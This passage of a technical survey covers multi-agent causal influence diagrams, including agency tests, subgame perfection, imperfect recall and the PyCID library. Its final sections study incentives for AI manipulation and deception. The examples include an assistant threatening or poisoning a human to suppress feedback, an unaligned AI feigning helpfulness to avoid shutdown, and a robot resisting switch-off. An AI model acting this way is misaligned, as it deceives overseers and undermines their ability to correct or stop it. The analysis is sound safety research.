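A natural mistake is to draw the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. In that diagram, the only path from the critic's decision to its utility is $Q \to Y \to W$, which contains neither the state nor the reward, so the single-agent test would find no control incentive on either. Yet actor-critic systems do learn to reach states with high reward. Kenton and colleagues say that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

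Drawing two agents corrects the labels, but freezing one agent at a time still doesn't reveal the incentive. With the critic frozen, the actor's only path to its utility is $A \to Y$. With the actor frozen, the critic's only path is again $Q \to Y \to W$. A suitable test would have to detect the two agents' joint influence.

For example, suppose the ranker is an actor-critic system and the notifier always messages agitated users and nobody else. The critic's most accurate predictions are then the ranker's expected rewards, which are 5 for balanced content and 8 for sensational content. If the users change so that sensational content agitates only 40% of them instead of 80%, the expected reward for sensational content falls to 4.

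| Users | Critic | Prediction for balanced content | Prediction for sensational content | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Trained | 5 | 8 | Sensational |
| Calmer | Frozen | 5 | 8 | Sensational |
| Calmer | Retrained | 5 | 4 | Balanced |

The actor doesn't adapt to the new users while the critic is frozen, however much more training the actor gets, but it adapts once the critic learns. Together, the actor and critic respond to how content affects people, although the actor alone does not.

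The actor and critic can also settle on a worse outcome than they could achieve. Suppose that, with the original users, the critic predicts 5 for balanced content and 0 for sensational content. The actor chooses balanced content, and the critic's prediction for that choice is right on average. Neither can gain by changing only its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but the system gets 5 when it could get 8. The critic would correct its prediction for sensational content only if the actor sometimes tried it.

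### Testing which parts are agents

Kenton and colleagues propose an experimental test for identifying agents without relying on intuition. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. An experimenter changes how one variable depends on its parents, keeps every other variable's dependence on its parents fixed, lets the component being tested retrain, and checks whether its decision rule changes.

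A variable is a decision if its rule changes when its rewards change, but would not change if the variable had no effect on anything. The ranker passes this test. It switches to balanced content if engineers cut its notification credit to 4 and retrain it, and there would be no reason for it to switch if its content had no effect.

The test also separates what an agent values for its own sake from what it uses as a means. The table shows that the ranker responds to changes in how content affects moods. It would stop responding to them if the notifier ignored moods, so the mood is only a means. The ranker's payoff affects nothing else, and the ranker still responds to changes in it, so the payoff is a utility.

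For the actor and critic, the test finds two decisions that serve different utilities, and therefore two agents. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions. The assumptions include that every agent responds optimally to every change, breaks ties consistently, and can learn about each change before settling on a policy. The experimenter must also be able to alter any dependence in the system. Real training runs will meet these conditions only roughly, but an engineer can still use the test as a thought experiment.

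The test has the odd consequence that a policy whose parameters no longer change is not an agent by itself, because it does not adapt to anything, although the policy together with its training process is. Likewise, a thermostat is an agent only together with its design process. The thermostat alone would keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this.

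The test also gives wrong answers in some cases. It groups decisions by the utility they serve, so it merges the human and robot of an assistance game into one agent. It can also mistake a decision for a chance node if that decision affects the agent's own reward only through another agent's adaptation. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic objection that whether the test finds an agent depends on whether the analyst writes the causal model with separate variables for the rules that govern it. They also object to the assumption that some of the model's variables represent utilities.

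Kenton and colleagues also suggested drawing the actor-critic system more simply, as a single agent that chooses $A$ to maximise $R$. The usual test then finds the expected control incentives on the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues gave no argument that this drawing was valid, but Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a simple model as a valid summary of a detailed one if changes to the detailed system, once translated into the simple model, lead to the same outcomes in both. They prove that the single-agent drawing meets this condition for their model of the actor and critic. The condition could not hold for the stuck pair above, because a single agent maximising reward would choose sensational content.

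Jørgensen and colleagues' approach also applies to other groups, and can measure how closely a group behaves like one agent. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. When countries adopted the median vote, the one-agent model's error was 88.6% lower than that of a baseline that predicted no change, but when a randomly chosen citizen decided, its error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's.

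Whether a collection of agents can act as one agent matters for AI systems made of many narrow services, each with its own short-term reward. Everitt and colleagues drew such a system in 2019 as a chain of agents that use one another's outputs, and observed that the system as a whole did not fit naturally into their agent-centred view. Jørgensen and colleagues have since explained what it would mean for such a collection to act as one agent, and proved that under some conditions it cannot. Roughly, if none of the merged parts adapts to changes elsewhere, merging them does not create an agent that does. They do not yet have a general theory of when a collective agent will emerge.

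### Joining smaller diagrams

Drawing the whole diagram of a large product may take more knowledge than any one person has. Benthall and Lujan give a rule for joining partial diagrams, but so far only for systems with one agent. A partial diagram may have open inputs, which are variables with no incoming arrows and no probabilities. Two diagrams can be joined at the variables they share, called the bridge, if each shared variable is an open input in at least one diagram. The combined diagram keeps all the nodes and arrows, and an open input takes its behaviour from the diagram that determines it.

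The same idea works for the ranker and notifier. The notifier's team could draw $S \to N$, $S \to U_N$ and $N \to U_N$, with the user's state as an open input. The ranker's team could draw $R \to S$, $R \to U_R$ and $N \to U_R$, with the notification as an open input.

In the ranker team's diagram, the user's mood has no outgoing arrows, so the ranker has no control incentive on it. Joining the two diagrams at $S$ and $N$ creates the path $R \to S \to N \to U_R$, which introduces the incentive. Neither team could have found it by checking only its own diagram, so an analyst has to repeat the incentive tests after every join.

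Joined diagrams can also still be solved in order, one part at a time. Benthall and Lujan prove that no downstream decision relies on an upstream one if the bridge is d-separated from the downstream rewards, given the downstream decisions and everything observed downstream. An analyst can then solve the downstream part once for each value of the bridge and use the answers upstream. If each part has 1,000 possible policies and the bridge has ten values, the analyst checks about 11,000 cases instead of a million.

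The bridge has to include every channel of influence. In a variation on their two-period savings example, Benthall and Lujan suppose that people who consumed a lot in the first period are harder to satisfy in the second. The bridge must then include first-period consumption as well as savings, and the consumer must take both into account when choosing again. Similarly, if notifications annoyed people more after sensational content, the notifier's reward would depend on the content as well as the mood. The bridge would have to include the content, and the notifier would have to observe it. Otherwise the notifier's best rule would depend on the ranker's rule.

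### Drawing a new system

These examples suggest a procedure for drawing an unfamiliar system. Such a system might be a product in which a search tool finds documents, a writer model answers questions from them, and a grader model scores the answers.

1. **List what is optimised, and on what signal.** Suppose that the search tool earns reward when the writer cites its document, the writer earns the grader's score, and the grader learns to match human ratings. These are three agents if all three keep learning. A grader that stays fixed while the others train is a chance node. If it is unclear whether a part optimises anything, the engineer can ask whether retraining would change its behaviour if its outputs had different effects.
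2. **Add what each part observes.** An information edge should show only what the part receives before it acts. The writer sees the question and the documents, but perhaps not the search tool's evidence about which documents are reliable.
3. **Add the causal effects.** For each pair of variables, the engineer asks whether setting one by hand would change the other. The answer can depend on how people use an output. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a stock-price predictor whose forecasts influence traders. If training compares a forecast with the price after those trades, the diagram needs an arrow from forecast to price, and a prediction of collapse can earn full reward by causing one.
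4. **Check the choice of variables.** Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables that one could clearly measure and set, and never two that are linked by definition. "The document is accurate" and "the document contains an error" should not be separate nodes. Omissions matter too. If the diagram left out the grader's score, their test could label the answer itself as the writer's goal.
5. **Join any partial diagrams and run the tests again.** In this product, a path leads from the search tool's choice of document, through the writer's decision to cite it, to the search tool's reward. The graph therefore admits a control incentive on what the writer cites.

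## 2021 to 2023: subgames and the choice between equilibria

A relevance graph gives an order in which to solve the components of a system, but the system may have several equilibria. The ranker and notifier have only one because anything the ranker shows agitates some users and leaves others calm. If balanced content left every user calm and sensational content agitated every user, the relevance graph would still be a single arrow from $R$ to $N$, but there would be two equilibria in which neither component randomises.

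In one equilibrium, the ranker shows sensational content and the notifier messages only agitated users, which earns the ranker 10 and the notifier −1. In the other, the notifier never sends anything, and the ranker shows balanced content because sensational content would earn it nothing. The ranker then earns 3 and the notifier 0. The notifier's rule is a best response because no user is agitated, so a plan to ignore agitated users does not lower its payoff.

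Game theorists call such a plan a non-credible threat, because an optimising notifier would abandon it as soon as an agitated user appeared.

### Three equilibria for two taxis

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the problem with the two self-driving taxis that park in turn outside an expensive or a cheap hotel. The following payoffs are invented but fit their description. A taxi alone at the expensive hotel earns 5, and a taxi alone at the cheap one earns 3. Two taxis earn 2 each if they share the expensive hotel and 1 each if they share the cheap one. The game has three equilibria without randomisation:

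| First taxi parks at | Second taxi's reply to "expensive" | Second taxi's reply to "cheap" | Payoffs (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | 5, 3 |
| Cheap | Expensive | Expensive | 3, 5 |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | 5, 3 |

In the middle row, the second taxi threatens to park at the expensive hotel whatever the first taxi does, so the first taxi parks at the cheap one. Carrying out the threat would earn the second taxi 2 when it could have had 3. The bottom row leads to the same parking as the top row, but it includes a poor reply that the second taxi never has to use. The top row is the only one in which every reply is the best available.

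Separating the top row from the others requires examining the second taxi's decision by itself, including in situations that the first taxi never brings about. A subgame is a part of a game tree that can be solved by itself. A set of policies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that some policies could reach. Hammond and colleagues defined subgames for MAIDs so that the same requirement could apply there.

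### Which parts of a diagram form a subgame

The definition needs an extension of s-reachability, the graphical test for whether one decision relies on another. An agent's best rule can depend on the probabilities of a chance node or the payoffs of a utility node as well as on other decision rules. The extended test works in the same way, except that the added node $\hat{V}$ can point into any node $V$, and stands for the choice of $V$'s probability table, payoffs or decision rule. $V$ is r-reachable from a decision $D$ if

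$$\hat{V} \not\perp \mathbf{U}_D \mid D, \mathbf{Pa}(D),$$

that is, if $\hat{V}$ is d-connected to a reward that $D$ can affect, given the decision and everything the agent observes there. As with s-reachability, only a failed test is conclusive.

A set of nodes then forms a MAID subgame if it meets two conditions:

- If a decision is in the set, every node r-reachable from that decision is in the set too.
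- If two nodes are in the set, every node on a directed path from one to the other is in the set too.

The first condition ensures that nothing outside the set can change which rules are best inside it, once the values of the outside variables are known. The second keeps the probabilities inside the set consistent with those of the whole game. The entire diagram always meets both conditions, so the useful subgames are the smaller ones, called proper subgames.

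For the notifier, the only r-reachable node is its own reward. The user's state is not r-reachable, because the notifier observes it and so doesn't need to know its probability. The set $\{N, U_N\}$ is therefore a subgame. It has two numerical versions, one for each value of the user's state, because that state lies outside the set but affects the notifier's reward. The notifier does best to hold when the user is calm and to send when the user is agitated. Subgame perfection requires the best action in both versions, which rules out the equilibrium in which the notifier never sends anything.

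The same step has a drawback for safety. The threat protected users by keeping the ranker on balanced content. Subgame perfection rules out that threat and leaves only the equilibrium in which every user is agitated.

Whether a trained notifier would behave this way depends on its training. A notifier trained only on calm users would have received no reward signal for agitated ones, so its response to them would depend on its starting parameters and how it generalised. Subgame perfection assumes that a component chooses well in every situation, including those it has never encountered. This is more plausible if training includes enough exploration, or varied enough data, to cover situations it would otherwise miss.

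### Solving from the inside out

An analyst can find the subgames using Koller and Milch's graph of groups, which Hammond and colleagues call the condensed relevance graph. Any set of nodes in this graph that includes every node its members rely on gives a subgame.

Their solving algorithm adapts Koller and Milch's divide-and-conquer method. For a single decision, it picks the best action for each possible setting of the variables outside the subgame. It passes groups of mutually dependent decisions to Gambit, an established program for solving games.

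For the taxis, the algorithm solves the second taxi's decision twice, once for each place where the first taxi might have parked. It then holds those replies fixed and compares the first taxi's payoffs, which are 5 at the expensive hotel and 3 at the cheap one. This produces the top row of the table without evaluating the other two rows. When two actions tie, the implementation keeps a separate partial solution for each, so it finds every subgame perfect equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

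### Parts that a game tree cannot separate

A subgame of a tree must contain everything that follows its starting point, and it cannot separate situations that a player cannot tell apart. In the original ranker and notifier example, the notifier does not know whether a calm user has seen balanced or sensational content. The branches for the two kinds of content therefore cannot be separated, and the tree has no proper subgames. The MAID has a proper subgame because the graph shows that the content is irrelevant to the notifier once it knows the user's state.

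The extra subgames can change which equilibria are subgame perfect. Hammond and colleagues vary their hiring example so that the firm cares only about whether a worker has a degree, not about the worker's temperament. Suppose a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard-working person and 2 for a lazy one. Suppose also that the firm gains 3 by hiring a graduate and loses 2 by hiring anyone else.

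In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the hiring algorithm rejects everyone. Rejecting graduates would be a mistake, but it has no effect because no graduate applies. The algorithm cannot observe a worker's temperament, so the game tree has no proper subgames and this equilibrium counts as subgame perfect. In the MAID, the hiring decision is a subgame by itself, where the best rule is to hire graduates. Workers of both types then go to university, since a job is worth more than the degree costs.

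Hammond and colleagues prove that the conversion between trees and MAIDs preserves Nash equilibria. Every subgame of the tree has a counterpart in the MAID, so subgame perfection is at least as strict in a MAID as in the tree, and sometimes stricter.

The extra subgames also reduce computing time. To measure this, Hammond and colleagues built a family of games in which every player simultaneously places a coin heads or tails up. All players except the first play matching pennies in pairs, where one partner wins if their two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first player wins 1 if every coin in the game shows heads.

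In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both partners to choose heads or tails with equal probability. With nine players, the tree has 512 leaves and no proper subgames, so a solver has to treat all nine decisions together. In the MAID, each pair is a separate subgame. The algorithm solves four two-player games, then finds that the first player should choose heads, which gives a 1 in 256 chance of winning.

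Finding an equilibrium through the MAID was about a thousand times faster with nine players. The game suits the method because the pairs don't affect one another. Hammond and colleagues expect similar times when neither representation has a proper subgame.

### Small mistakes

Subgame perfection cannot choose between equilibria inside a group of decisions that all rely on one another, because such a group has no smaller subgames. For these cases, Hammond and colleagues also brought trembling-hand perfection into MAIDs, which requires each policy to remain a best response if the other agents occasionally make mistakes. The formal definition uses altered games in which every agent must choose every action with at least some small probability. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of equilibria of these altered games converges to it as the minimum probabilities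 shrink to zero.

Their example is two governments whose cyber-defence algorithms each decide, at the same time, whether to attack the other. The paper's description fits these illustrative payoffs:

| | Other side attacks | Other side does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | −1 | 0 |
| **Do not attack** | −3 | 0 |

There are two equilibria without randomisation, one in which both algorithms attack and one in which neither does. Suppose each algorithm has a 1% chance of attacking by mistake. Attacking then has an expected payoff of −0.01 and not attacking has −0.03, so each does better by attacking. Peace is an equilibrium only if each is certain that the other will not attack. Mutual attack is the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, although it is worse for both than peace.

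A second example has components that optimise different rewards in one workplace. Robot one fills orders in a warehouse and can move quickly or slowly. If it moves quickly, it breaks something with probability 1/3. Robot two sees how fast robot one is moving and decides whether to patrol. On patrol it repairs any breakage, but half the time it also obstructs robot one, which then earns nothing. Otherwise, robot one earns 5 for a quick order or 2 for a slow one, and loses 3 for a breakage. Robot two earns 6 if everything ends up in good repair and pays 1 to patrol. The expected payoffs are:

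| Robot one | Robot two | Robot one's payoff | Robot two's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Patrols | 2 | 5 |
| Quick | Stays put | 4 | 4 |
| Slow | Patrols | 1 | 5 |
| Slow | Stays put | 2 | 6 |

Subgame perfection requires robot two to patrol if and only if robot one moves quickly. Robot one's payoff is then 2 at either speed, so subgame perfection does not determine which speed it chooses. Small mistakes by robot two make moving quickly the better choice. If robot two sometimes fails to patrol when it should, the expected payoff from moving quickly rises slightly above 2, and if it sometimes patrols when it should not, the expected payoff from moving slowly falls slightly below 2. In the trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, robot one therefore moves quickly and breaks something a third of the time.

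In both examples the refinement removes the safer outcome. It selects equilibria for robustness to error, so an analyst who wants the safer outcome has to change the payoffs. For instance, if robot one earned 3 for a slow order instead of 2, it would strictly prefer to move slowly, and sufficiently rare mistakes by robot two would not change that.

### Components that forget

All of this assumes that an equilibrium exists. Under the behavioural policies described so far, an agent that randomises does so separately at each decision. Under a mixed policy, an agent picks a complete plan at random at the start and follows it throughout. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed policies, but there may be none in behavioural ones.

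Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, list what an analyst can conclude from the relevance graph:

| Cycles in the relevance graph | What is guaranteed to exist |
|---|---|
| None | An equilibrium without any randomisation |
| None among any single agent's own decisions | An equilibrium in behavioural policies |
| Some among one agent's own decisions | Only an equilibrium in mixed policies |

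The condition in the middle row is sufficient recall. A notifier that forgets yesterday's message still has sufficient recall if that message is irrelevant to today's reward. When every agent has sufficient recall, a subgame perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies also exists.

Hammond and colleagues give a two-agent game in which the guarantee fails, and Fox and colleagues retell it as a story. Alice and Bob play matching pennies, and Alice wins if the coins match. Bob has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two moves differ, he forfeits and loses 1, as he would in an ordinary loss.

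Let $p$ be the probability that Bob submits heads, and $q$ the probability that he says heads on the day. Neither player can be predictable in an equilibrium. If Alice always chose the same side, Bob would choose the other side twice, and Alice would then want to switch. So Alice has to randomise, and she will do this only if Bob is equally likely to end up with two heads as with two tails:

$$pq = (1-p)(1-q), \quad \text{which gives} \quad p + q = 1.$$

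Bob's moves then agree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. He forfeits at least half the time, and his wins and losses in the remaining games cancel out, so he expects −0.5 at best. But he could expect at least 0 by choosing the side Alice chooses less often both times. His policy is therefore not a best response, and no equilibrium in behavioural policies exists.

Bob's problem disappears if he can toss a coin once, before the game, and consult the result both times. He then plays two heads or two tails with equal probability, never forfeits, and remains unpredictable.

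If a system calls a model twice without passing the first answer to the second call, the model can be in Bob's position. A planner and a sender that share a reward can be in the same position if the sender cannot see what the planner observed or did. Together they form a single agent with imperfect recall, even though neither module forgets anything. Fox and colleagues point out that such teams can use mixed policies if they agree on a random seed before they start.

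A shared seed also changes the diagram, because it is a common cause of the decisions that use it and can open paths between parts that looked separate. Hammond and colleagues extend the two-agent game to one that, for this reason, has no subgame perfect equilibrium, even in mixed policies. If components share a source of randomness, the engineer should draw that source as a node and run the tests again.

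Fox and colleagues distinguish forgetfulness from absent-mindedness, in which an agent cannot tell whether it has already made a decision. The standard example is a driver who passes two identical exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. The driver cannot tell the exits apart, so the same rule has to apply at both. Never leaving earns 1 and always leaving earns 0, but leaving with probability 1/3 earns

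$$\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 1 = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

This driver needs a fresh random draw at each exit, because a single seed drawn at the start would produce the same action at both. By contrast, a forgetful agent like Bob can always do as well with some fixed plan as with any behavioural policy, as long as the other agents' policies stay the same.

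People's memories are hard to model, but *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) observes that it is usually clear what AI agents will and will not remember. Absent-mindedness is common in reinforcement learning, where engineers often train one policy that sees only the current state and use it at every time step. Fox and colleagues note that when several such agents interact without a fixed end, there may be no equilibrium in such policies.

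If no equilibrium exists, the methods described so far cannot predict where training will settle, and the components might keep adapting to one another indefinitely. Sufficient recall can be checked quickly from the graph alone. Without sufficient recall, deciding whether an equilibrium in behavioural policies exists is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every diagram.

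### What PyCID computes

Hammond and colleagues implemented these methods in PyCID, an open-source Python library. A user lists the arrows (seven in the hiring example) and states which decisions and rewards belong to which agent. PyCID can then use the graph alone to draw the relevance graph and its condensed version, list the subgames, and check for Pfeffer and Gal's reasoning patterns. It can also remove information edges that agents can ignore.

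To compute equilibria, the user also has to supply the possible actions, the probabilities and the payoffs. As of 2023, PyCID could find every Nash and subgame perfect equilibrium in which no agent randomises. For games with two agents, it also used another library to find equilibria in behavioural policies. It could export larger games with randomisation to Gambit.

The library's tests for value of information and control incentives covered only diagrams with one agent, so an analyst had to hold the other components' behavior fixed to use the tests. It supported interventions on causal diagrams, but not counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case. It also cannot check whether the arrows match the real system, or predict which of several equilibria training will reach.

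### Components in a cycle

Hammond and colleagues' original hiring example shows why the last of these limits matters. Here the firm cares about temperament but sees only education. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Half of all workers are hard-working, and their payoffs are as before. The worker's decision and the hiring decision rely on each other, so the diagram has no proper subgames. It has three kinds of equilibrium:

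| Who goes to university | Whom the algorithm hires | Worker's expected payoff | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree | 5 | 0.5 |
| Half of the hard workers | All graduates, and 80% of the rest | 4 | 0.5 |
| Everyone | All graduates, and at most 60% of the rest | 3.5 | 0.5 |

In the bottom row, the firm learns nothing about a worker from a degree, because everyone has one. Workers still pay for degrees because they would be less likely to get a job without one. Trembling-hand perfection does not single out one kind of equilibrium either, because each kind has a version that survives some pattern of small mistakes.

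The firm earns 0.5 in all three equilibria, so the team that owns the hiring algorithm could not tell from its own reward which one the system was in. Testing one side at a time would not help, because either test would confirm the equilibrium the system was already in. If an engineer froze the workers' behaviour in the top or bottom row and retrained the algorithm, the algorithm would have no incentive to change how it treats the applicants it actually sees. If the engineer froze the algorithm instead, the workers would have no incentive to change their behaviour.

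An engineer therefore has to analyse all the components in a cycle together, computing every equilibrium of the group and checking whether the worst is acceptable. The engineer then has to solve any decisions that rely on the group once for each equilibrium.

Adding a mediator can make further outcomes possible. Fox and colleagues study a hiring game in which an applicant sends one of two free signals. Without a mediator, the signals carry no useful information and the employer hires nobody. They then add a mediator that privately advises each agent when it makes its decision. The mediator picks one signal at random as a password and tells it only to hard-working applicants, while lazy ones get a random suggestion. It advises the employer to hire anyone who gives the password.

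Lazy applicants guess the password half the time, so two thirds of those who give it are hard-working, which is enough to make hiring worthwhile. The applicant's expected payoff rises from 0 to 3.5 and the employer's from 6 to 6.5. The timing is essential because if the mediator gave each applicant a full plan at the start, covering both temperaments, lazy applicants would learn the password too. An orchestrator that passes messages between AI components could act as the mediator, so an engineer should include it in the diagram.

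Sometimes a different design removes the cycle. If the algorithm in the original hiring example could observe temperament directly, its best rule would no longer depend on why workers get degrees. The hiring decision would become a subgame whose only optimal rule is to hire hard workers and reject lazy ones, whatever their education. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the algorithm would follow this rule and nobody would pay for university. The firm's expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. The average worker's expected payoff would fall to 2.5, lower than in any of the three original equilibria, because lazy workers would no longer get jobs.

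## 2022 to 2026: manipulation and deception between learning agents

In the examples so far, every component has a fixed reward. If an AI assistant instead learns its reward from a person, a second agent can change the assistant's behavior by influencing that person's feedback. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) called this a neglected problem in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*. Earlier work had studied how a single agent might manipulate the human who teaches it, but not a human who teaches another agent.

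### The vaccine game

Their example has two teams, M (the manipulator) and T (the target). Each consists of a human and an AI assistant who share a reward. There are two types of vaccine, and the reward of team $j$ is

$$R_j = \theta_j N_1 + (1 - \theta_j) N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of each type that exist at the end, and $\theta_j$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the team's human favours type one. Only the human knows $\theta_j$. Both humans say which type they prefer, and each assistant then makes either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each.

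Ninety vaccines of type one are worth $90\theta$, while 50 of each type are worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is. So type one alone is best only if $\theta$ is above 5/9, and type two alone is best only if $\theta$ is below 4/9.

To see why M would interfere, suppose $\theta_M$ is 0.9 and $\theta_T$ is 0.1, and an assistant with no feedback treats every value of $\theta$ as equally likely. The assistant expects 45 from making a single type, so it makes 50 of each.

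| What T's human does | What T's assistant makes | Worth to M | Worth to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference | 90 of type two | 9 | 81 |
| Says nothing | 50 of each | 50 | 50 |

Silence is worth 41 to M. In the paper, M's assistant gets it by threatening to destroy all the vaccines. If T's human gives in, team T gets 50 from its own assistant's vaccines and 9 from the 90 that M's assistant makes. If T's human refuses, team T gets nothing, so giving in is better.

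The threat works only because Ward and colleagues assume that M's assistant can commit to it. Destroying the vaccines would hurt M too, so without commitment the threat would not be credible and subgame perfection would rule it out. In an Alignment Forum post with the same title, Ward (2022) used a version without a threat, in which M's assistant poisons T's human, who then gives no feedback.

The post also defines a manipulation incentive in terms of payoffs, whereas Pfeffer and Gal defined manipulation as a pattern of paths. An agent has an influence incentive over a variable if some policy that is worse for the agent would have changed the variable, whichever best responses the other agents chose. The incentive is manipulative if the variable is another agent's action and the influence leaves that agent worse off. If the influence leaves that agent better off, Ward calls it a cooperation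 incentive. An employer who pays a bonus for finishing early would usually have a cooperation incentive, because the worker gains. The ranker has a manipulation incentive, because agitating users leads the notifier to send more messages and leaves the notifier worse off.

### The shared value prior

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's proposed remedy is to have the assistants assume that people want similar things. With this "shared value prior", M's assistant assumes that

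$$|\theta_M - \theta_T| < \varepsilon,$$

and what T's human says becomes evidence about M's own reward. An agent will manipulate another's action only if that is worth more than seeing what the action would have been, and the prior makes seeing it more valuable.

In the vaccine game, the remedy works if $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/18. If the two humans name different types, their values of $\theta$ lie on opposite sides of one half. Since the values are less than 1/18 apart, both must lie between 4/9 and 5/9, where making 50 of each is best. For example, if $\theta_M$ is 0.52 and $\theta_T$ is 0.48, an assistant for team M that had silenced T's human would know only that its own human preferred type one. It would make 90 vaccines of that type, which are worth 46.8 to team M, 3.2 less than 50 of each.

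Much in this example also depends on the prior being true. If it is, the two teams want almost the same vaccines, so M had little to gain from manipulation anyway. A false prior would lead the assistant to draw the wrong conclusion from honest feedback. With the original values of 0.9 and 0.1, M's assistant would hear the humans disagree, infer that neither cared much, and make 50 of each vaccine, from which its own human would get 50 instead of 81.

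Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong and could cause failures of coordination. They list four other drawbacks:

- Observing the other human becomes less valuable as the assistant grows more certain of its own reward.
- Some manipulation is itself informative. Whether people give in to a threat reveals something about what they want.
- Influencing the other human may simply be worth more than observing them, even with the prior.
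- An assistant that values the other human's feedback might interrogate that person to extract as much information as possible.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pressed the first of these in a comment on the post. He asked whether the prior was at best a temporary solution, since an agent would start manipulating once it had learned all it could about its reward. He was already wary of building in a possibly false assumption, and more so if the benefit would not last. In the vaccine game, an assistant that already knew $\theta_M$ was 0.52 would make 50 of each without listening to anyone else's human.

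Ward largely agreed. He suggested that the assistant might stay uncertain longer if its human were also unsure, or if preferences changed with time and context. He was not sure he endorsed the prior, but thought an assumption about the training environment that encourages cooperation was the right type of solution. He had found it hard to think of anything more robust.

The post also proves that manipulation can make a person's preferences impossible to learn. If a manipulator can make its target behave in any way it likes, and its choice does not depend on the target's preferences, then the target's behaviour carries no information about those preferences. An assistant that cannot tell whether someone is manipulating its human has the same difficulty, even if nobody is.

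### Deception without beliefs

A threat changes what people say without misleading them. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) covers cases where one agent misleads another. It defines an incentive to deceive without referring to anyone's beliefs or intentions, because attributing these to AI systems is controversial.

Their main example is a shutdown game. An AI is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or unaligned, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help people, then a human sees this choice and decides whether to shut it down. An aligned AI earns 1 for helping and −1 for not helping, while an unaligned AI earns the reverse. Either type also earns 10 if it stays on and −10 if it is shut down. The human earns 1 for shutting down an unaligned AI or leaving an aligned one on, and −1 for a mistake.

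In one equilibrium, the AI always helps and the human never shuts it down. An unaligned AI gets −1 + 10 = 9 by pretending to be aligned, but would get 1 − 10 = −9 if it revealed its type to a human who shut down unhelpful AIs. The human's expected utility is 0, but would be 1 if the AI's type were visible.

The definition compares this game with one in which the human can see the AI's type. The AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its type if three statements hold:

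1. The AI has an influence incentive over the human's decision. Here, if the AI acted according to its type, the human would shut it down half the time.
2. The AI would have no such incentive if the human could see its type, so its influence depends on what the human doesn't know.
3. The human acts differently from how they would act if they could see it.

The definition is deliberately broad. In another of the paper's examples, an AI guarding a diamond is rewarded for accurately predicting the diamond's location, and it gives its predictions in coordinates too precise for its operator to understand. Under the definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive, even though it gains nothing from the operator's ignorance. In a third example, an AI that wants to prevent missile launches can withhold an intelligence report it has not read. It has an incentive to deceive if the report is more likely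 than not to indicate that no attack is coming, because an uninformed human would then not launch.

A broad definition offers strong assurance, because a system that never deceives in this sense has not misled anyone, even by accident. Ward and colleagues also prove that if the AI can affect the human's payoff only through the human's own action, the human does best when the AI is truthful. However, the definition does not distinguish the diamond's guard from the AI that avoids shutdown, and most philosophical accounts reserve "deception" for intentional acts. *AI Deception* (2025) also defines deception without reference to intention, but requires that the false belief change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour, which would exclude the guard.

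### What an agent intends

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as intending an outcome of its action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent, provided that the other action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would burn, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway. Intermediate steps also count as intended. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would not resist if nobody were going to switch it off.

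The formal definition compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat\pi$ that it could have followed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}\right].$$

On the right side of the inequality, the agent follows $\hat\pi$, but the variables in a set $Y$ keep the values they would have had under $\pi$, only in the settings $W$. A setting is one complete draw of everything random in the model. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if the inequality holds and would fail for any smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$.

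$Y$ can contain several variables because an agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, but keep the money if the gift brought only one of these benefits. Requiring $Y$ to be as small as possible excludes side effects, such as ending up on the charity's mailing list.

The settings matter because the same outcome can be intended in one setting and accidental in another. Suppose a recommender earns reward whenever a video plays, and some users fall asleep with the app running. The recommender intends videos to play for users who stay awake because of what it shows them, but not for sleepers, whose videos would have played whatever it recommended. Under Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition, on which this one builds, an agent could count as intending an outcome it had no way to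 influence.

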